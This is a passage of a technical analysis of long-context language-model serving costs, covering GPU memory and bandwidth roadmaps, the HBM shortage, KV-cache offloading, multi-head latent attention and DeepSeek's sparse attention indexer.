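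The equations support Pope's doubts about hardware. L* depends on the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth, which Pope says stayed close to 300 from Nvidia's A100 to its B100. Faster chips therefore cut the cost of long and short contexts in the same proportion. Rubin shifts the balance against long contexts. With 35 petaflops of 4-bit training performance (the launch figure in Tom's Hardware) and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, its ratio is about 456 by Pope's way of counting. This makes L* about a third shorter for the same model than at a ratio of 300.

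### Memory per chip and per rack

Most of the recent growth in memory has come from connecting more GPUs. In 2022 the largest group of Nvidia chips with a fast shared connection was an eight-GPU server, which held 640 GB. Pope says that the move to 72-GPU racks with the Blackwell generation was mostly a product decision and faced no major technical barrier. The first of those racks, the GB200, has 192 GB per GPU, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). Later Blackwell chips reached 288 GB, and Rubin has the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*.

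The next step on Nvidia's roadmap was supposed to be much bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes a GPU package with 1 TB of HBM and a rack with 144 of these packages, planned for 2027. The last column of the table shows how many users of Llama 3.1 405B, each with a million-token context, would fit in memory after loading the weights.

| System | GPUs | HBM per GPU | Total HBM | Million-token users |
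|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 0 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 25 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 38 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 38 |
| Rubin Ultra rack, as announced | 144 | 1 TB | 147 TB | 284 |
| Rubin Ultra rack, smallest version tested | 144 | 192 GB | 27.6 TB | 52 |

Rubin holds no more users than the GB300 but serves them faster. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) calculated a 2.74-fold increase in bandwidth from the launch specifications, but Nvidia's later cut to the bandwidth specification reduces this to about 2.4-fold. The same rack therefore produces about 2.4 times as many tokens per hour at long contexts, which lowers the cost of serving them.

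Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and timelines, thinks developers can reach longer useful contexts by brute force, with larger racks and longer training. Based on the 147 TB rack, Nesov projected that if Nvidia delivered Rubin Ultra in 2027, data centres would have it in 2028, perhaps with models trained for it on older hardware. Models trained on the new racks would follow in 2029. Nesov also argued that a model learning a job from its context doesn't need to remember every word, only to retain skills about as well as a person who read a book a year ago.

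The projected rack's 147 TB of memory would be enough to hold the contexts of 28 users of Llama 3.1 405B with ten million tokens each, or two with a hundred million each. Bandwidth would increase less than capacity. DatacenterDynamics reported 4.6 PB/s for the rack in March 2025. At that speed, reading all the memory once takes 32 milliseconds, about twice as long as on the current rack, so users with full windows would get their tokens at about half the speed.

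But Nvidia may not build that rack. It has tested versions of Rubin Ultra with only 192 or 256 GB because it fears a shortage of HBM, according to a report by The Information summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. The research firm SemiAnalysis also reported that the rack had been delayed to 2028, but Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving toward stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve.

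Nvidia had not settled Rubin Ultra's memory design by August, according to the market research firm TrendForce in 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. TrendForce thinks Nvidia's first goal for Rubin Ultra is faster data transfer and its second is to sell more GPUs. If Nvidia has to cut something, it will probably use fewer layers per stack, which reduces capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that Nvidia is also developing its own version of HBM and promises 30 percent more bandwidth than standard HBM. Future hardware may therefore speed up long contexts more than it increases the number that fit on a GPU.

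With 192 GB per GPU, a Rubin Ultra rack would hold 52 users with million-token contexts instead of 284, if Nvidia keeps 144 GPUs per rack. Each GPU would hold fewer such users than a Rubin GPU does today. Nesov's dates would then be too early, at least for models with large caches.

### The shortage and the years to ten million tokens

Memory makers can't meet demand. SK hynix, which supplies HBM to Nvidia, has requests for more than twice as much memory as it can ship, and its output is effectively sold out through 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that the company expects the shortage could last through 2030. Patel relayed an estimate that the largest data-centre operators are spending half their 2026 capital budgets on memory, and Pope found it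 believable.

These warnings come partly from a company that benefits from high prices. SK hynix had an operating margin of about 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and customers who fear a shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. But its shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak because investors worried that AI spending would slow. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to a risk of overcapacity later. A slump in AI investment could make long contexts cheaper within a few years without any new method.

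If spending doesn't slump, past growth gives a rough idea of how long hardware alone would take to lengthen the window. HBM per GPU grew 3.6-fold in about four years, from the H100 to Rubin. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes a little over seven years, so a provider that now serves one million tokens could serve ten million around 2033 with the same model design and the same number of users per GPU. Reaching two million would take a little over two years. These times depend only on the ratio between the two windows, not on the current size of the model's cache.

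The result for bandwidth is similar. Pope estimates that bandwidth grows 1.5- to 2-fold per generation. With a new generation every two years, a tenfold increase would take about seven to eleven years, though Rubin's bandwidth improved faster than that.

Total HBM supply is growing faster than memory per GPU. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to rise by 50 to 60 percent in 2027. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in five to six years. But providers will use much of the new memory for more users and larger models. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix plans only to double its production capacity over five years. Its output in bits could grow faster than that, because newer chips can fit more bits on each wafer.

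These estimates may be optimistic about cost. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, so a GPU with more memory may not offer more memory per dollar. Amodei told Patel that the computing capacity the industry builds, measured in electrical power, roughly triples each year. If HBM shipments grow by only 50%, chip designers will have to fit less memory for each unit of power. TrendForce says some cloud companies are already considering this for their own chips.

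Better hardware alone can therefore extend windows somewhat past one million tokens, but at the recent pace of improvement, reaching ten million at a similar price would take most of a decade, and reaching a hundred million would take twice as long. Amodei's view is reasonable for windows of a few million tokens, even if no one finds a better method. To offer much longer windows this decade at a normal price, providers would need to shrink the cache or read less of it.

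### Moving caches out of HBM

Providers can also make better use of the HBM they have. A chat user spends most of the time reading and typing, and an agent often waits for a program to finish. During these pauses, the server can move their caches to cheaper memory and use the freed HBM for other requests.

The Vera Rubin rack launched with 54 TB of CPU memory, enough to hold 104 Llama 3.1 405B caches of one million tokens each. The connection between the CPUs and GPUs carries 65 TB/s, so moving one of these caches back to the GPUs takes at least 8 milliseconds if it is spread over the whole rack. Recomputing the cache from the text would take the entire rack about 17 seconds, even at full speed.

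Flash storage is slower but more plentiful. Hashrate Index describes a new Nvidia storage platform, CMX, that extends GPU memory into flash specifically for KV caches. Ordinary memory has also become scarce. TrendForce reports that Nvidia decided to halve the processor memory in Vera Rubin, which would leave room for 52 of the caches instead of 104.

Pope chooses between types of memory by comparing how long a cache will be stored with how long it takes to read everything on the device. The two times should roughly match. If the cache is removed much sooner, moving data takes up too much of the device's bandwidth. If it stays much longer, it takes up space that a slower, cheaper device could provide. Pope gives approximate read times of 20 milliseconds for HBM, one to ten seconds for ordinary memory, a minute for flash and an hour for a spinning disk.

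API prices suggest that providers already do this. Patel quoted a normal price of $5 per million input tokens, $6.25 to store the processed input for five minutes, and a separate price to store it for an hour. Reading it back costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again. Pope guessed from the two storage times that the provider uses flash for the five-minute option and spinning disks for the hour, and was "kind of shocked" that anyone would still use disks.

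If agents spend three-quarters of their time waiting, offloading lets a rack serve up to four times as many of them with the same HBM. Offloading requires no change to the model, and it may be part of what Amodei meant by moving memory around.

Storing caches in processor memory doesn't reduce the HBM that active users need, however. If the rack left the 38 caches there and read them over the connection for every token, each step would take at least 300 milliseconds, and users would get about three tokens per second instead of 68. A model with ordinary attention therefore needs its whole cache back in HBM to generate tokens at a normal speed.

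## Multi-head latent attention: a smaller cache entry for each token

Storing less for each token is the most direct way to fit more context on the same chips. Between 2019 and 2023, designers shrank each cache entry by letting attention heads share keys and values. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention (MLA).

### Sharing keys and values between heads

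*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, the most extreme form of sharing, in which all heads use one set of keys and values. Shazeer tested it on a translation model with eight heads, widening the feed-forward layers so that the multi-query version had the same 211 million parameters as the original. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the translation score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. On a language modelling test, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 29.9 to 30.2.

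Shazeer also tried two other models with the same cache size. One with a single full-size head had a perplexity of 31.2, and one with eight very small heads had 30.9. Much of the benefit of many heads therefore seems to come from their different queries, which take up no cache memory. But the translation test used sequences of only 128 tokens, so it didn't measure how sharing affects long inputs.

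*GQA*, a later paper from Google, reports that several multi-query models trained from scratch all became unstable and failed when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Grouped-query models converted from a multi-head model appeared to be stable. In tests on Google's T5-XXL, the version with eight sets of keys and values was nearly as fast as the version with one shared set and scored almost as well as the multi-head version. The multi-head version averaged 47.2 points and took 1.51 seconds per sample. The version with one set scored 46.6 in 0.24 seconds, and the version with eight sets scored 47.1 in 0.28 seconds.

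DeepSeek found a larger loss in its May 2024 paper on the DeepSeek-V2 model, which compares three models of about seven billion parameters, each trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the multi-head model scored 45.2, the grouped-query model 41.2 and the multi-query model 37.9. These results are hard to compare with Google's because Google converted a finished model and tested it mostly on summaries, while DeepSeek trained its models from scratch and tested them on exam questions. Google also scored the summaries by word overlap, a measure its own team considered flawed.

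### How latent attention works

MLA stores one short vector, called the latent, for each token in each layer, and uses learned matrices to compute every head's keys and values from it. DeepSeek introduced MLA in V2 and kept it in V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full equations. The numbers below are for V3, which has 61 layers with 128 heads each.

A token enters a layer as a vector h of 7,168 numbers. The layer multiplies it by a down-projection matrix D to get the latent c, which has 512 numbers. For each head i, up-projection matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ produce a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

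c = D h

kᵢ = Aᵢ c

vᵢ = Bᵢ c

The keys and values of all heads come to 32,768 numbers, 64 times as many as the latent. In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share the same keys, but in MLA each head has its own keys because each has its own Aᵢ. The keys can't all vary independently, since they come from the same 512 numbers. The model learns which information to keep because D, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are trained with the rest of it.

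If the model had to rebuild the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every decode step, the extra work would be enormous. It avoids this by changing the order of multiplication. The score for an earlier token is the product of the current query qᵢ and that token's key:

qᵢ · (Aᵢ c) = (Aᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

On the left, the model has to apply Aᵢ to every earlier token. On the right, it applies Aᵢᵀ once, to the current query, and compares the result directly with the stored latents. Engineers say that the query absorbs the up-projection. The same trick works for the values. If wⱼ is the attention weight of token j, then

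Σ wⱼ (Bᵢ cⱼ) = Bᵢ (Σ wⱼ cⱼ)

so the model averages the latents first and applies Bᵢ once at the end. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, describe decoding as three steps: convert the query, run multi-query attention on the latents, and convert the output. The latent serves as both key and value, so the chip reads it only once.

This trick fails for keys that carry position information in the usual way. Most language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. If R(m) is the rotation at position m, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

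(R(m) qᵢ) · (R(n) Aᵢ c) = (Aᵢᵀ R(m−n) qᵢ) · c

The converted query now contains the distance m−n, so the model would need a different query for every earlier token. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo et al., 2025) gives this as the reason MLA has to treat position separately.

DeepSeek's solution is a second, much smaller key. The layer computes 64 numbers directly from h, rotates them and stores them beside the latent as a position key r, which all heads share. Each head's query gets a matching rotated part pᵢ, and the full score is

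((Aᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c + pᵢ · r) / √(128 + 64)

The latent carries the content and r carries the position. The cache size is

cache bytes per token = (latent dimension + position dimension) × layers × bytes per number

For V3 this gives (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares that with 327,680 bytes for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516,096 for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use GQA. A million tokens would take 70 GB in V3, slightly more than Llama needs for 128,000 tokens.

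The number of heads doesn't appear in the formula, so extra heads take no cache memory, but they do require more arithmetic. During decode, each V3 head works with 576 numbers per earlier token to compute the score and 512 to compute the average. Ordinary keys and values would need 192 and 128, so absorption multiplies attention's arithmetic by 3.4. This is usually worthwhile because chips have far more spare computing speed than spare bandwidth. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) cites estimates that computing speed triples every two years while HBM bandwidth grows 1.6-fold.

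The saving also depends on the serving software, and is lost entirely if the software handles full keys and values. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with 27 layers, needs only 15,552 numbers per token in latent form. But *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that the standard mode of Transformers, a widely used software library, handles this model's full keys and values, which take 138,240 numbers per token.

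### Where DeepSeek-V2's 93.3 percent came from

DeepSeek reported that V2 cut the KV cache by 93.3 percent compared with its earlier model, DeepSeek 67B, and raised maximum generation throughput to 5.76 times that of the earlier model. These figures compare two complete systems, and MLA is only one of the differences between them.

DeepSeek 67B already used GQA with eight KV heads. It had 95 layers and stored 389,120 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a much later design stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first generation, which implies a baseline of about 389,000 bytes. V2 has only 60 layers, and DeepSeek stored V2's cache at about six bits per number for the throughput test. The table applies the changes one at a time.

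| Step | Bytes per token | Reduction in this step | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (GQA, 95 layers, 16 bits) | 389,120 | | |
| Replace GQA with MLA | 109,440 | 3.6-fold | 72% |
| Use 60 layers instead of 95 | 69,120 | 1.6-fold | 82% |
| Store about 6 bits per number | 25,920 | 2.7-fold | 93.3% |

The last row matches DeepSeek's figure exactly. MLA is the largest single factor, but using fewer layers and storing the cache in fewer bits together shrank the cache 4.2-fold, slightly more than MLA did. A GQA model could also make both of those changes.

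MLA's contribution to throughput is even harder to isolate. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 21 billion parameters per token, so its computation outside attention takes less than a third of the arithmetic that DeepSeek 67B's does. DeepSeek also stored V2's weights in eight bits for the test. The smaller cache certainly helped by allowing larger batches, but the 5.76-fold gain can't be attributed to MLA alone.

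### Accuracy compared with other designs

DeepSeek tested MLA against full multi-head attention in two pairs of mixture-of-experts models. In the larger pair, with about 250 billion parameters, the MLA model scored 59.0 on MMLU and the multi-head model 57.5, although the MLA cache was only 4 percent as large. In the smaller pair, the MLA model scored higher on three of four tests. If MLA saves memory without losing accuracy, it is better than GQA, which lost four points in DeepSeek's test.

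But DeepSeek never published a direct comparison of MLA and GQA, as *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) points out. Two academic groups have since compared the two in smaller models.

Liu and colleagues trained models of 2.9 billion parameters on 98 billion tokens, adjusting the feed-forward layers so that every version had the same total size. MLA had the lowest average perplexity, at 13.73, compared with 13.86 for multi-head attention, 14.14 for GQA and 14.31 for multi-query attention. It averaged 58.8 percent on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, about a point more than each of the other three. Its cache was less than a third the size of GQA's.

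Zadouri and colleagues got a less favourable result for MLA at 1.47 billion parameters, where it averaged 59.1 percent on seven tests and GQA with four KV heads averaged 60.2 percent. At 876 million parameters, MLA scored 56.7 percent with a position key of 32 numbers and 57.8 percent with one of 48, against 56.9 percent for GQA. Differences of a point between small models can easily come from settings like the size of the position key, or from chance.

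MLA probably matches GQA at the same model size and may beat it, while using much less memory. But these experiments are weak evidence about long contexts, because Liu and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and common-sense questions are short. A latent could be accurate enough for a few thousand tokens and still lose details that the model needs to tell apart among a million. DeepSeek-V3 did well up to 128,000 tokens at finding one sentence hidden in a long text, but that is one of the easiest long-context tasks.

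### Converting existing models

A developer doesn't have to train a new model to get MLA. Meng and colleagues proved that any GQA layer can be rewritten as an MLA layer with a cache of the same size. In GQA, several query heads use copies of the same key. Copying the columns of the matrix that produces the key has the same effect, and a matrix with repeated columns can be factored exactly into a down-projection and an up-projection. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the down-projection is the original key and value matrices and the up-projection selects the part that belongs to each group.

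The reverse is impossible, because MLA can give every head a different key and GQA can't do so within a group, so MLA is at least as expressive for the same memory. The proof leaves out rotary encoding. The rewritten model saves no memory, but it has the benefit that further training can make the copied keys differ.

Meng and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The smaller model grew from 7.6 to 7.7 billion parameters. After the same fine-tuning, the converted models were more accurate than the originals, especially in mathematics and coding. When they added the parameters in a simpler way, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by only 0.15 points. The gain seems to depend on how they split the matrix, and they had not yet explained why.

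Ji and colleagues shrank the cache by converting a trained model to multi-head latent attention. They first removed the rotation from most of each key, keeping it on the parts that contributed most to the attention scores. They then compressed the rest of the keys together with the values, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix with smaller ones. Finally, they trained the model on a small amount of text to recover its performance. For Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with full multi-head attention, this took six billion tokens, 0.3 percent of the original training data.

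| Llama2-7B version | Cache reduction | Common-sense average | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | none | 60.2 | 27.4 |
| MLA, largest latent | 69% | 59.5 | 27.1 |
| MLA, middle latent | 81% | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| MLA, smallest latent | 88% | 59.0 | 24.4 |
| Original design, 4-bit cache | 75% | not reported | 27.5 |
| MLA, largest latent, 4-bit cache | 92% | not reported | 26.9 |

The long-input scores fall faster than the common-sense scores as the latent shrinks, so short tests can fail to show a loss that matters for long windows. Storing the original cache at four-bit precision saved more memory than using the largest latent, without reducing accuracy. But combining the two methods worked well, shrinking the cache to a thirteenth of its original size while lowering the LongBench score by only half a point.

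The experiment is encouraging for small models with short windows. Ji and colleagues didn't try Llama 3 because they lacked the computing power to fine-tune it on 128,000-token inputs. Llama2-7B also stores a separate key and value for every head, so it has more to compress than a GQA model. The smallest GQA model they tested, with 135 million parameters, lost 2.4 points of common-sense accuracy when its cache was cut by 81 percent, four times as many as Llama2-7B lost.

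### Splitting one latent across chips

The main technical objection to MLA is that its cache is hard to split across chips. Large models usually run with tensor parallelism, in which each chip handles some of the heads in every layer. A GQA model with eight KV heads can store one on each of eight chips. In MLA, every head needs the whole latent, so every chip must store and read a full copy of the cache.

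The table shows how many cached numbers each chip reads per token and layer in the designs that Liu and colleagues compared. Each head has 128 numbers.

| Design | 1 chip | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA with eight KV heads | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 |
| MLA | 576 | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| Two latents (GLA-2) | 576 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Four latents (MLRA-4) | 576 | 320 | 192 | 192 |

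With four chips MLA has already lost its advantage, and with eight it reads more than twice as much per chip as GQA.

Serving engineers can avoid this by giving each chip different users and having it compute all heads for them, so that the server stores each latent only once. This works well with many users whose inputs are similar in length. With few users, some chips are idle, and when one user has a very long context, the other chips may have to wait. Each user's cache must also fit on a single chip. V3's cache for a million tokens would nearly fill an H100's memory but only a quarter of a Rubin GPU's. For longer contexts, each chip could hold the cache for a different part of the text, though the chips would then have to combine their results in every layer.

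Researchers have also changed the design itself. Zadouri and colleagues proposed grouped latent attention (GLA), which uses several smaller latents and assigns each one to a group of heads. Liu and colleagues' multi-head low-rank attention (MLRA) cuts the latent into four pieces, computes attention for all heads on each piece separately, and adds the results. *TPLA* (2025) also splits the latent but lets every head use each slice. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) introduced group-query latent attention, which lets heads in a group share up-projections. A server can then run the same weights in compact latent form or as ordinary GQA, depending on its chips.

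In tests on single requests with contexts from 131,000 to 2.1 million tokens, MLRA decoded about 2.8 times as fast as MLA, but only 1.05 to 1.26 times as fast as GQA. MLA was therefore less than half as fast as GQA in these tests. Zadouri and colleagues measured up to twice MLA's throughput with GLA on eight H100s, and about 2.5 times MLA's throughput for a mix of short and long requests.

However, that GLA version had eight latents of 256 numbers each, so its total cache was about four times as large as MLA's. A provider short of HBM would give up most of the memory saving to get the extra speed. The splitting problem is a good reason to prefer GQA or a variant when a few users want fast answers, but a weaker one when many users have long contexts, because capacity then matters more and MLA can store each token once.

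### Which developers adopted it

Nine months after V2, many large developers still used GQA and had announced no plans to switch, according to Meng and colleagues. DeepSeek used MLA for V3 and its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI adopted it for Kimi K2 in 2025, while Alibaba kept GQA for Qwen3-32B, according to Liu and colleagues.

Vizuara AI Daily's *Shrinking the KV cache* (2026), adapted from an article by Raschka, describes GQA as the compromise that dominated from 2024 to 2026. In 2026 several developers used alternatives to multi-head latent attention. Google's Gemma 4 shares keys and values between layers, and ZAYA1-8B computes attention entirely within a compressed space. DeepSeek itself moved in V4 to a design that merges neighbouring tokens.

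Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether those models use MLA. If Pope's estimate of about 1,667 bytes per token for Gemini 3.1 is even roughly right, Google's model reads far less than V3's 70,272 bytes per token, and MLA alone couldn't explain the difference.

MLA's slow adoption may reflect a lack of software rather than a poor design. Developers already had well-tested software for GQA. In early 2025, Ji and colleagues still found it hard to work with models converted to MLA above seven billion parameters, because DeepSeek had not released its software for running MLA across several chips. But developers who badly needed longer windows would presumably have accepted that inconvenience unless they had an equally good alternative.

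### Longer windows or cheaper ones

MLA passes the size test for an algorithmic unlock. It stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, while GQA with eight heads of the usual size stores 2,048. That 3.6-fold reduction equals about four years of growth in HBM per GPU. It came from a single change that probably didn't reduce accuracy.

It is less clear whether multi-head latent attention made longer windows practical. DeepSeek's window grew from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with V2, but GPT-4 Turbo had offered 128,000 six months earlier, and Llama 3.1 reached the same length with GQA two months later. The longer window also needed a separate training step. DeepSeek first trained V3 on sequences of at most 4,000 tokens. It then rescaled the position keys with a method called YaRN and trained for 1,000 steps at 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 at 128,000. This extension took 119,000 GPU-hours, about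 4 percent of the total. DeepSeek used a similar approach for V2. YaRN also works with ordinary rotary keys, so DeepSeek could have extended a GQA model the same way.

MLA let more people use that window at once. With its weights in eight bits, V2 leaves about 404 GB free on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. If the cache is in 16 bits, that is enough for 45 users with 128,000 tokens each, compared with 12 if the same model had eight GQA heads. DeepSeek could have offered 128,000 tokens without MLA, but serving them would have cost several times as much.

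DeepSeek's later models fit this reading. V3 kept the 128,000-token window, although its cache would have allowed a much longer one, and DeepSeek reached one million tokens only with the V4 generation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) also treats MLA as a source of efficiency. It lists MLA among three techniques that helped DeepSeek release the best open model of its time with a tenth of the computing power used for Llama 3.

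On newer hardware, the same saving could allow longer contexts. A Vera Rubin rack has room for about 285 V3 users with a million tokens each, or 28 with ten million, compared with 38 Llama 3.1 405B users with a million. At $2 per GPU-hour and the chips' full 16-bit speed, a million output tokens from V3 would cost at least $2.40 with a million-token context and $24 with a ten-million-token context. The $24 is not far above the $16 for Llama with a million-token context. A developer still using a model like Llama could therefore get close to ten million tokens with a method from 2024, which counts against the claim that this length needs a new breakthrough.

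But MLA uses up the spare computing power that made it attractive. Llama's attention performs about 16 operations for every byte of cache it reads, while V3's performs about 240. Rubin can do only about 210 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic already limits V3's output speed at a million tokens. Shrinking the latent's storage further, for example by using fewer bits, would fit more users but wouldn't produce more tokens per hour unless the arithmetic also became faster.

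Prefill is worse because, with MLA, attention's arithmetic still grows quadratically with context length, which Zhao and colleagues call a "formidable challenge" for extremely long contexts. At one million tokens, V3's attention takes about 34 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, partly because the mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces the arithmetic in the rest. A full Vera Rubin rack would need about nine seconds to process the input. At ten million tokens, it would need more than 14 minutes, and at $2 per GPU-hour, processing the input alone would cost about $35.

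## Sparse attention: reading only part of the cache

Multi-head latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry for each new token. Sparse attention reads only some of the entries. This can work because a small fraction of the tokens usually gets most of the attention weight, as Hwang notes in *LOCKS* (2026).

Skipping a cache entry saves bandwidth and arithmetic for the current token but doesn't save memory, because the server has to keep the entry in case a later token needs it. Some methods delete entries anyway to save memory. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, tested both approaches and found that deletion hurts accuracy when a deleted token becomes relevant later. The method that kept every entry did better on most tasks but didn't reduce peak memory.

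### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, and changed only one thing in the architecture. It added DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes in detail. Before each attention step, a small scoring network called the lightning indexer compares the current token t with every earlier token s:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

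The indexer computes several short queries qₜⱼ and their weights wₜⱼ from the current token, and it stores one short key kₛ for each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. V3.2's indexer has 64 such queries per layer, according to Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*. The layer then keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary latent attention on those alone. DeepSeek set k to 2,048. (This k counts tokens, while the k in Pope's equations stood for bytes.)

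The indexer can't learn directly from the model's prediction errors, because a token is either in the top k or not, and that choice has no useful gradient. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate the model's own attention, in two stages. During the first, a warm-up, the model kept using dense attention and DeepSeek trained only the indexer. The target was the model's attention weights, summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to one. Training reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between this target and the indexer's output. The warm-up ran for 1,000 steps and used 2.1 billion tokens.

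In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the top-k selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. It trained the main model on its prediction errors and kept training the indexer to match the attention weights, now only over the selected tokens. The conversion avoided training a new model from scratch but still took a lot of compute.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long tasks. User ratings of the experimental V3.2 and its predecessor were nearly equal in November 2025, and V3.2 scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long inputs. But V3.2 had received almost a trillion extra tokens of training, which could hide a small loss from sparsity. None of these tests used inputs close to one million tokens.

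DeepSeek reported the savings as cost curves, which it estimated from its own service on H800 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. It called the speedup on long inputs significant. The model's dimensions allow a more exact estimate for one million tokens.

### One output token at one million tokens of context

V3.2 was built for 128,000 tokens, so this example is hypothetical. It uses V3's 61 layers and 1,152 bytes per latent entry, and assumes that each indexer key has 128 one-byte numbers.

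| For one output token | Dense attention | Top-k attention |
|---|---|---|
| Latent entries read, all layers | 61,000,000 | 124,928 |
| Latent data read | 70.3 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Indexer keys read, all layers | none | 61,000,000 |
| Indexer data read | none | 7.8 GB |
| Total read | 70.3 GB | 8.0 GB |
| Total stored | 70.3 GB | 78.1 GB |

The model reads 488 times fewer latent entries but only about nine times fewer bytes, because the indexer still scans the whole context. The indexer's keys make up 98 percent of the bytes still read. If the server stored the latents in eight bits instead of sixteen, the reduction in bytes read would be only about 4.5-fold.

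A ninefold saving still matters a lot for price. On the Vera Rubin rack, with the same idealised assumptions as before, a million output tokens would cost about 30 cents instead of $2.40 with a million-token context, and about $3 instead of $24 with a ten-million-token context. But the rack would hold slightly fewer users with a million tokens each, about 257 instead of 285, because it also has to store the indexer keys.

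Prefill gains less from sparse attention. At one million tokens, the indexer would need almost seven times as much arithmetic as the model does outside attention, though the whole prefill would take about a quarter as much arithmetic as with dense attention. At ten million tokens, prefill would take about three minutes on the rack and cost $7, compared with more than 14 minutes and $35 with dense attention. Running the indexer in eight-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the time and cost again.

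Pope told Patel that in some of DeepSeek's sparse attention papers, the amount of data read from the cache grows with the square root of the context length, and he called this a way out of the bandwidth problem. V3.2 doesn't fit that description, because its main attention's workload stays constant beyond 2,048 tokens, while its indexer's workload grows in direct proportion to the context length.

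### The indexer becomes the bottleneck

Measurements on real models confirm that the indexer's small term becomes large in long contexts. For V3.2 at 128,000 tokens, Dilbaz and colleagues found that the indexer's scan took two thirds of the time a layer spends on attention during decode. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) measured a prefill of one million tokens on two newer models that use DSA. Scoring and selecting took 53 percent of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58 percent on GLM-5.3, even though both models' indexers need less computation than V3.2's.

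Engineers can reduce this overhead in several ways. Every layer normally scans all earlier tokens separately, but *IndexCache* (2026) lets some layers reuse another layer's selection. In tests by Dilbaz and colleagues, keeping the indexer in one layer out of eight made V3.2 decode 28 percent faster at 128,000 tokens. They got a 32 percent speedup with indexers in one layer out of four by running each indexer at the same time as its layer's attention, which used an earlier layer's selection.

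Park and Hwu group similar indexer keys into clusters. The model scores one representative per cluster, then scores individual keys only in the highest-scoring clusters. This raised prefill throughput at one million tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The number of clusters still grows with the context, but much more slowly than the number of keys, because each cluster on GLM-5.3 has about 128 keys.

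None of these changes yields a several-fold improvement for the whole model, and none is a breakthrough. They are steady engineering improvements to a design that was new in 2025, which is what we would expect if Amodei is right.

### Keeping the unread part in cheaper memory

Sparse attention still requires storing the cache. Dilbaz and colleagues could fit only six 128,000-token requests at once on a server with eight H200 GPUs, partly because tensor parallelism copies the latents to every GPU.

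But sparse attention makes it easier to store the cache outside HBM. A model with dense attention needs its whole cache in HBM, but V3.2 would need only its indexer keys there. The latents could stay in CPU memory, and only about 144 MB of selected entries would have to be transferred from there for each output token.

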